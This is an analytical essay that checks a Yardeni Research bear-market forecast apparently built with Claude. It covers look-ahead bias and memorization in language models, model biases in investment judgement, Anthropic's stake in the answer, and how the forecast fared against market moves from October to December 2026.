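A small coding error can change the results. Suppose the rule defines a bear market by daily closing prices, but the program uses only the last price of each month. The S&P 500 fell 22% in 1966 by daily closes but about 18% by month-end closes, so the program would not count 1966 as a bear market, and the base rate would drop from 29% to about 27%. Rerunning the program would repeat the mistake, but anyone who recomputed 1966 by hand would find it.

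A model can also generate dozens of indicators in a minute, which makes it more likely that one will fit the data by chance. If 20 useless indicators each have an independent 5% chance of looking good in a test, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Readers can allow for this only if the firm keeps a list of the indicators it tried and rejected.

A firm might instead ask Claude to rate the danger in credit markets from 0 to 100. The answer is a judgement, although it looks like a measurement, and changing the question or the model may change the number. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that measures built with language models diverge even when the text is the same.

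An AI model is least reliable when recalling similar cases from memory, because writers have devoted far more text to famous crashes than to booms that faded quietly. It may also get the details wrong. In *Claude*, Ritholtz (2026) published a conversation in which he asked the model about its weaknesses. The answers included a warning that it produces plausible statistics that can be false, and advice to make it run calculations in code. The advice is sensible, but a model's description of itself is no substitute for testing it.

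### Look-ahead bias in language models

Look-ahead bias is an error in which a test of the past uses information that was not available at the time. In an ordinary statistical test, the error comes from the data, such as when a program evaluates January using figures the government published in March. A language model can make the same error even when the data contain no later information, because its training on later events affects how it interprets the data. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on earlier text might rate the article as optimistic, while one whose training text covers the 2008 crash might rate it as negative.

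For the same reason, a model that has processed thousands of accounts of the crash of 2000 cannot judge 1999 as an investor could at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues list judgements of similarity, risk and importance among the tasks that hindsight can distort.

Hindsight could easily make the meter's percentage too low. Someone who knows that no bear market followed the 1994 rise in Treasury yields will be tempted to call that rise a false alarm and the 1999 rise a trigger. A count of cases without triggers would then exclude most of the crashes from the start.

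Suppose that share prices were as high as today's on 30 past dates, and that 10 of those dates were dangerous because a bear market soon followed. An investor without hindsight might see triggers on 4 of the 10 dangerous dates and 4 of the 20 safe ones. That leaves 22 dates without triggers, of which 6, or 27%, are dangerous. A judge with hindsight might see triggers on 8 of the dangerous dates and none of the safe ones. That also leaves 22 dates, but only 2 of them, or 9%, are dangerous. These numbers are invented to match the meter's, and they show only that hindsight could produce such a figure. A human expert who remembers 2000 can make the same error, so a written rule for identifying triggers matters whether a person or a model applies it.

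#### What the experiments found

Lopez-Lira and colleagues measured how much financial history GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, can reproduce. Its training data end in October 2023. They asked it for figures from particular dates, giving it no other information, and compared its answers for dates before and after that cutoff.

| Question to GPT-4o | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
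| Direction of the day's change implied by that level, share correct | 81% | 46% |
| 10-year Treasury yield, average error | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| Year of a day's front-page headlines, share correct | 98% | 29% |

The 16.87% error exaggerates the contrast because the index rose strongly after the cutoff while the model's answers stayed near older, lower levels. The direction of the daily change is a fairer test. GPT-4o got it right about four times in five before the cutoff and no more often than chance afterwards.

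The researchers then told GPT-4o to ignore any information after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, but there were at most six such quarters.

Removing names and dates did not reliably help either. GPT-4o correctly identified every Apple, Meta and Microsoft earnings call from transcripts without those details. Market data may be just as easy to recognise. For instance, a CAPE of 43.5 points to early 2000 even without a date.

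A newer paper, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model's own statements about what it knows can solve the problem. It used 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, the share prices of 50 large companies and Federal Reserve decisions. Each question had three or four possible answers. The researchers excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, which left 1,340. Guessing would score about 27% on these.

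GPT-5, another OpenAI model, got 76% right. The researchers also asked a version of each question in which every answer came with a statement that the model either knew the value or was guessing. GPT-5 chose "I know" for only 38% of the facts. In the plain version, it had correctly answered 61% of those it marked as unknown. For example, it picked the right closing share price for Intel in January 2021, $55.51, but chose the option stating that it didn't know the value.

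Qian and colleagues also told the models to assume an earlier date and answer as they would have then. GPT-5 then claimed to know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. For dates its knowledge covered, 82% of the answers it labelled as predictions were correct, compared with 39% of all its answers for later dates. A firm that tested GPT-5 on the earlier period would overestimate its forecasting accuracy by more than a factor of two.

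The size of the problem depends on the model. Meta's Llama 3.3 got only 43% right and did no better than guessing for periods after mid-2021, although Meta says its training data runs to December 2023. Neither study tested Claude. A recent Claude model very likely has such memories too, but their effect on the meter would depend on which job the model did.

Researchers disagree about how far a model's forecasts can be trusted for dates its training data cover. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that nobody can separate skill from memory for those dates, because a correct forecast could come from either. But Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, write that economists can manage the problem by choosing the model and research design carefully.

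One such choice is a model trained only on text from before the test period. Qian and colleagues tried three families of these models, but they were small and scored close to guessing both before and after their cutoffs. Another option is to wait for new events. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests estimates of economic indicators in real time, so the answers cannot be in the training data. That works well for monthly figures, but the outcome of a two-year forecast made in October 2026 may not be clear until October 2028.

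### Preferences in investment analysis

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models for built-in preferences. They used 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for at least five years. For each company, a separate model invented equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling the shares, and every argument predicted a 5% change in price. Each of the six models then chose ten times whether to buy or sell, with the arguments in random order.

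The score is 0 if a model splits its choices evenly and 1 if it makes the same choice every time. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, scored 0.84 for technology companies and 0.63 for producers of basic materials. GPT-4.1, from OpenAI, showed no significant difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sectors. For four of the six models, scores differed significantly by company size and were generally higher for larger companies.

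The formula used by Lee and colleagues gives ten decisions to sell the same score as ten decisions to buy. The scores therefore show that the models' decisions were more consistent for large companies, which may be because their training data contained more about them. They don't establish that the models preferred large companies, which is how Lee and colleagues interpret them.

When the study presented arguments that a recent price trend would continue and arguments that it would reverse, all six models leaned towards reversal, four of them to a statistically significant degree. A model with this leaning would tend to expect a fall after a long rise and a recovery after a sharp drop. If Claude shares this leaning, its scores would lean towards alarm near a market high and reassurance after a sell-off.

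The preferences were also hard to shift when the evidence was mixed. The models nearly always changed their choice when every argument opposed it, but far less often when some arguments supported it. Even when the opposing arguments predicted a 15% move and the supporting ones only 5%, most models switched less than 60% of the time. The credit market of October 2026 offered similarly mixed evidence, with calm average spreads but distress among weak AI borrowers. A model's starting view could therefore have affected its score. But the experiment used invented arguments, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models might simply compare the numbers.

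The user's opinion can influence a model too. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) found that models agreed with analysts' ratings significantly more often when the input included them. If Yardeni Research gave Claude the firm's own commentary, Claude's score might largely repeat the firm's view. Running the same request with and without the commentary would show how much it changed the score.

### Anthropic's stake in the answer

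Anthropic is part of the boom that the meter measures. Its IPO on 19 November 2026 came soon after the meter's release, and widespread fear of a crash could have hurt the share sale. This is a conflict of interest, but the meter's reading does not clearly help the company. The low chance of a bear market would help it sell shares, but the finding that AI shares are in a bubble would not. A customer's use of Claude does not automatically give Anthropic a say in the results, so any favouritism would more likely come from the model itself.

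The studies of preferences described here don't settle whether models favour their makers. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, tested seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that they consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple shares. Apple made none of the seven models, so the example doesn't show models favouring their makers, but it does show that a model can favour a company without being told to.

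A firm could test for favouritism. Suppose Claude rates Anthropic at 70 and a similar AI company at 60, while a model whose maker has no stake in either company rates them at 63 and 60 from the same figures. Claude puts Anthropic 10 points ahead and the other model puts it 3 points ahead, a difference of 7 points. If the firm swaps the two companies' names and the extra 7 points follow Anthropic's name to the other company's figures, they come from the name rather than the figures.

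Replacing Claude with a model from OpenAI, Google or Meta would not remove the conflict, because those companies also benefit from the boom. Giving the model less to judge would help more. A program that counts bear markets in public data produces the same number whichever model wrote it, provided it follows the same rules. Readers can see and change any choice that biases the program, such as leaving out 1987 or setting an odd cut-off, but they can't do this with a bias in the model's own judgement. The code is still not neutral if Claude chose the indicators, so the reasons for each choice also need checking.

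### A procedure for checking the meter

Yardeni Research could carry out all five of these checks, and outsiders could do most of them if the firm published enough detail.

1. **Fix the rules before looking at the results.** The firm writes down the indicators, the test for similarity, the definition of a bear market and the time limit, and only then runs the count. It is too late to do this for the October reading if the firm adjusted the rules along the way. But the firm can publish the current rules and leave them unchanged, which would make later readings a fair test.

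2. **Recompute one reading by hand.** In the earlier example of a similarity rule, October 2026 and March 2000 differ by 0.01 points in the yearly change in the 10-year yield and by 0.61 points in the Baa spread. Dividing 0.61 by the typical variation of 0.5 gives a distance of 1.22, and the yield difference is too small to alter it. A program that reports 0.61 has skipped the division, and with a cut-off of 1.0 it would wrongly count March 2000 as similar.

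3. **Rerun with another model.** If Claude wrote the code, a second model should write a new program from the same written rules without seeing the first, and the two lists of similar dates should match exactly. If Claude set the scores, a large disagreement means that they depend on the choice of model. Agreement is weaker evidence, because different models learn from much of the same text. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes correlated bias among trading signals from language models that were supposed to be independent.

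4. **Remove one indicator at a time.** If dropping a single indicator changes the verdict, the meter depends heavily on that choice. The example below uses five invented scores, each from 0 (calm) to 100 (danger), and treats an average above 55 as a warning.

| Indicators included | Average |
|---|---|
| All five | 51 |
| Without valuation (70) | 46 |
| Without the 10-year Treasury yield (90) | 41 |
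| Without the policy rate (20) | 59 |
| Without the Baa spread (15) | 60 |
| Without share issuance (60) | 49 |

This meter gives a reassuring reading with all five indicators, but removing either the policy rate or the Baa spread changes the reading to a warning. A designer who hadn't thought to include one of those two would have published the opposite conclusion.

5. **Publish the data and code.** If Claude set any scores, the firm should also publish the exact requests, the model version and every answer, including those from runs it rejected. Data providers may not allow the firm to release everything. Even so, a list of the similar dates, with what happened to share prices after each one, would let readers recompute the 9% and see how many separate booms it comes from.

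## Testing the reading against the market since October 2026

Readers can compare the meter's forecast with how share prices have moved since October 2026, though they can't inspect its code. The S&P 500 fell into a correction in November, and by 4 December it had recovered part of the loss without reaching a bear market. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value in two months. The 9% forecast runs until October 2028, so it could still prove right or wrong.

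### From the October record to 4 December

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, closed at records on Tuesday 6 October. They finished at 7,818.93 and 27,599.79, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, had just said that demand for computing still exceeded supply, and Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion. But few companies shared in the gains. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was still about 5% below its August peak, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

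AI shares fell sharply in the week of 12 October. Yardeni wrote that the rout had convinced "naysayers" that the bubble was bursting. But on 14 October the S&P 500 closed only 1.3% below its record, and a week later it was "pressing record levels" again, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Up 0.46% as Nasdaq Leads the Market Higher* (2026).

A second slide began at the end of the month. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the best-known index of chip stocks, dropped 7.2% on Friday 30 October and another 3.4% on Monday 2 November. By Monday's close, the Nasdaq-100 was 10% below its October peak, enough to count as a correction, while the S&P 500 was down only 4%, according to Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026).

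The Democrats then won both houses of Congress on 3 November, after a campaign in which many voters had turned against new data centres. Shares rose the next day. In *We Promised You Buying Opportunities After The Midterms*, Yardeni (2026) attributed the rise to relief that President Trump had accepted the result and that the war with Iran had not flared up again. He wrote that investors began to consider what the result meant for AI investment on Thursday 5 November. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% that day, the Nasdaq Composite 5.5% and the chip index 12.0%. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq closed at 24,315, about 12% below its record.

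The worst week of the month ended on Friday 20 November. The S&P 500 lost 8.6% and the chip index lost 17.1%, its worst week since 2001, Faisal (2026) reported in *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market*. This time the losses spread beyond technology, and the Dow fell 8%. The Nasdaq-100 traded more than 20% below its record during Friday's session, but it "barely escaped at the closing bell", Lange (2026) wrote in *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*.

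Nvidia's shares jumped 31% on the following Monday, after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive following a brief departure. But on Wednesday 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was again 20% below its record, and the fall had wiped out more than $8.5 trillion of market value, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Bloomberg report. Those figures come from the first hour of trading, so the index may not have closed that low.

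Prices then recovered somewhat before AI shares fell again on Friday 4 December. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% to close at 7,297.07, and the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.4% to close at 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was running nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Yet an hour before the close, more stocks in the S&P 500 were up than down, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

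### Yardeni's comments in November

Yardeni had been predicting since September that buying opportunities would follow the elections, and on the evening of 5 November he concluded that the day's plunge was the one he was waiting for. On 14 November he wrote that the market was calm on the surface and that the S&P 500, then at 7,561.67, was "set for another rally" that would take it to 7,900 by the end of the year. The index lost 8.6% over the next five trading days. From its close on 4 December, it would have to rise 8.3% in less than four weeks to reach his target.

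The early results of the 5 November call are poor but inconclusive. Someone who bought a fund tracking the Nasdaq Composite at that day's close was down 7% by 20 November and about 0.5% on 4 December. That path is not unusual. International Business Times' *Nasdaq Entered Correction Territory* (2026) describes a review of ten earlier Nasdaq corrections, in which further losses were common over the next month but the index generally recovered within six months. By that standard, May 2027 is a fair time to judge the call, though ten corrections are a small sample.

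On 23 November, the first trading day after the worst week, he published a free post on Yardeni QuickTakes called "The Big Picture: Plunge Protection". The "Plunge Protection Team" is Wall Street's nickname for a group of senior American financial officials that President Reagan set up after the 1987 crash. Some investors believe the group props up share prices.

Two days later, in *A Thanksgiving Serving Of Economic Optimism*, Yardeni (2026) gave his clearest forecast on the meter's subject. He and Griepentrog expected that the correction "won't turn into a bear market". They acknowledged that the recession worry was plausible, because valuations have often fallen before recessions while analysts were still predicting strong earnings. But they argued that investors had also feared a recession in 2018 and 2020, and that no recession followed either time.

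Those precedents are weak support. The US did have a recession in early 2020, although it lasted only two months, and the S&P 500 fell 34%. In 2018 the index fell 19.8%, just short of a bear market. Yardeni may have been thinking of 2022, when the recession that many economists predicted never arrived, but shares fell 25% anyway.

He also cited the Investors Intelligence Bull/Bear Ratio, which divides the share of investment newsletters that are optimistic by the share that are pessimistic. It fell from 3.88 in mid-August to 1.13 in late November. Contrarian investors treat a low ratio as a reason to buy because they think most people who wanted to sell have already sold. But Yardeni noted that in bear markets and long corrections, the ratio has dropped below 1.00 and stayed there for weeks. A reading of 1.13 could therefore come near the end of a short correction or partway into a bear market.

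The firm does not appear to have published a second reading of the meter outside its paywall. In its public posts in November, it discusses the risk of a bear market but gives no new percentage, so non-subscribers can't tell whether the sell-off changed the 9% reading.

### How far each index was from a bear market

The table treats 6 October as the peak for both indexes and sets each index's threshold 20% below its peak. The S&P 500 was near its record again in late October, and any higher close after 6 October would raise its threshold slightly.

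| | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Record close, 6 October | 7,818.93 | 27,599.79 |
| Bear-market threshold | 6,255.14 | 22,079.83 |
| Close on 20 November | 6,910.39 | 22,617.73 |
| Total fall from the record by then | 11.6% | 18.1% |
| Further fall needed from there | 9.5% | 2.4% |
| Close on 4 December | 7,297.07 | 24,186.78 |
| Total fall from the record by then | 6.7% | 12.4% |
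| Further fall needed from there | 14.3% | 8.7% |

The last two rows don't add up to 20% because they are percentages of different levels. On 4 December the Nasdaq was still above the threshold by 7.6% of its record level, or 8.7% of its lower level that day.

On 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite had just fallen 5.3% in a single session, and another day like that could have put it in a bear market. The S&P 500 was never that close on the dates in the table. For much of the autumn, its other industries partly offset the fall in AI shares. Between 3 August and 13 November, healthcare companies in the index gained 16.4% and makers of everyday consumer goods gained 10.8%, according to Yardeni. If technology and communication companies still made up 45% of the index, as in October 2025, they would have to fall by about another 32% from the 4 December close to bring the S&P 500 to the bear-market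 threshold with all other stocks unchanged.

Chip stocks had already met the 20% rule. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The drop from its peak was at least as large, because the peak cannot have been lower than the index's level at the end of September, where that figure starts. Six chip companies also accounted for more than 60% of the Nasdaq-100's decline to 25 November, and Nvidia alone for about 23%, according to figures in 凤凰网. Nvidia was therefore responsible for about 4.6 percentage points of the Nasdaq-100's 20% loss, and all the companies outside those six for less than 8.

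The meter's 9% forecast could thus still be open or have already missed, depending on which shares it covers. The S&P 500 had not entered a bear market by 4 December. But if the forecast refers to AI shares and the firm measures those by the chip index, they entered one within about two months. A 9% chance would have been a strange forecast for chip stocks in any case, because they swing much more than the broad market and fell at least 20% in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025.

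### Scoring the forecast in October 2028

Before anyone can score the forecast, the firm has to settle which date counts as the start of a bear market. Suppose the S&P 500 never regains its record of 6 October 2026 and closes below 6,255 in the summer of 2027. Someone who dates a bear market from the day the index crosses that threshold would count this one against the forecast, because it came within two years of the release. But if the meter came out after 6 October, a person who counts only bear markets that peak after the release would record the forecast as a success. The firm could prevent this dispute by publishing the release date, the index and the counting rule now, before anyone knows which choices would favor the forecast.

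The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 9% forecast of a bear market scores 0.09², or 0.008, if none comes and 0.91², or 0.83, if one does.

| Forecast for the two years | Score if no bear market | Score if a bear market |
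|---|---|---|
| 9%, the meter | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| 19%, from Yardeni's September odds | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 29%, the base rate since 1950 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 50%, a coin toss | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which discourages forecasters from exaggerating. If the true chance is 29%, someone who always forecasts 29% will average 0.206 over many forecasts, and someone who always forecasts 9% will average 0.246, hardly better than the coin toss. The gap of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. Because the forecast closer to the true chance scores better in the long run, the meter's 9% will beat the 29% base rate only if the true chance is below 19%, the midpoint between them.

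A single result is weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose a reader thinks the true chance of a bear market within two years is equally likely to be 9% or 29%. Two years without a bear market would happen 91% of the time in the first case and 71% of the time in the second, so that outcome should raise the reader's confidence in the 9% only from 50% to 56%. A bear market would be more informative and should lower that confidence to 24%. Even that would not refute the meter, because events with a 9% chance happen about one time in eleven.

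Waiting alone would not solve the problem either. Twenty separate two-year forecasts would take 40 years, and luck could still obscure the result. If the meter read 9% each time and was correct, there would be about two bear markets on average, compared with about six if the true chance were 29%. But there would still be about a one in ten chance of four or more bear markets if the true chance were 9%, and about a one in eight chance of three or fewer if it were 29%.

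The Brier score also doesn't work for forecasts without probabilities, such as Reilly's index levels, which Ma reported in September. To reach Reilly's 8,250 by the end of 2026, the index would now have to rise 13% in under four weeks. His 6,500 for the end of 2027 could still come true, but it is only 17% below the October record. A fall to that level would still leave the meter's 9% with a good score of 0.008, unless the index first reached a much higher peak.

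### What a series of readings would add

Regular readings would show whether the meter responds to events. As share prices fall, a bear market measured from the October record becomes more likely because part of the fall has already happened. A very crude model gives the size of this effect. It assumes that the S&P 500 moves at random with no upward trend and yearly swings of typically 16%, and it ignores valuations, credit and interest rates. On 6 October, the model gives about a 32% chance that the index will close 20% below that day's record within two years. The chance of reaching the same level by October 2028 is about 65% on 20 November and about 48% on 4 December.

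Adding an upward trend of 5% a year lowers the first and last of those figures to about 20% and 35%, but the chance still rises by more than half between October and December. If the meter still showed 9% on 4 December, the firm would need a good explanation. For example, the drop might have made shares cheap enough to offset the danger, but the firm would have to show that similar past cases support this.

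A meter can earn a better score by raising its reading before a bear market. Suppose two meters start at 9% and publish a two-year forecast every month for a year. One stays at 9%, and the other rises five points a month to 64%. If a bear market comes within two years of every reading, the second meter has the better average score, 0.43 against 0.83. If none comes, the first does better, with 0.01 against 0.16. The twelve forecasts cover nearly the same period, so they are not twelve independent tests, but their scores still separate a meter that rose before a bear market from one that didn't.

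One investment newsletter already publishes such a series. Lango (2026), in *Our 13-Signal AI Bubble Checklist Says the Peak Isn't Here Yet*, counted 7 of 13 warning signs on 25 October and cited strong chip orders and full data centres as evidence that the boom would continue. Three weeks later, Lango (2026), in *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, again counted 7 of 13, although the chip index had lost 12% in one day since the first count. The worst week for chip stocks in 25 years began the morning after the second count. An unchanged count may be sensible if the signs track orders and construction, which change more slowly than share prices. Because both counts are public, readers can see that the checklist gave no extra warning before that week. They can't check the meter in the same way.

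Yardeni Research could also get results much sooner by forecasting smaller falls over shorter periods. A forecast that the S&P 500 will close at least 10% below its last peak within three months could be scored four times a year, or eight times before October 2028. If Yardeni Research had made one on 6 October, when the index set a record, it could already be scored, because the index closed 11.6% below that record on 20 November.
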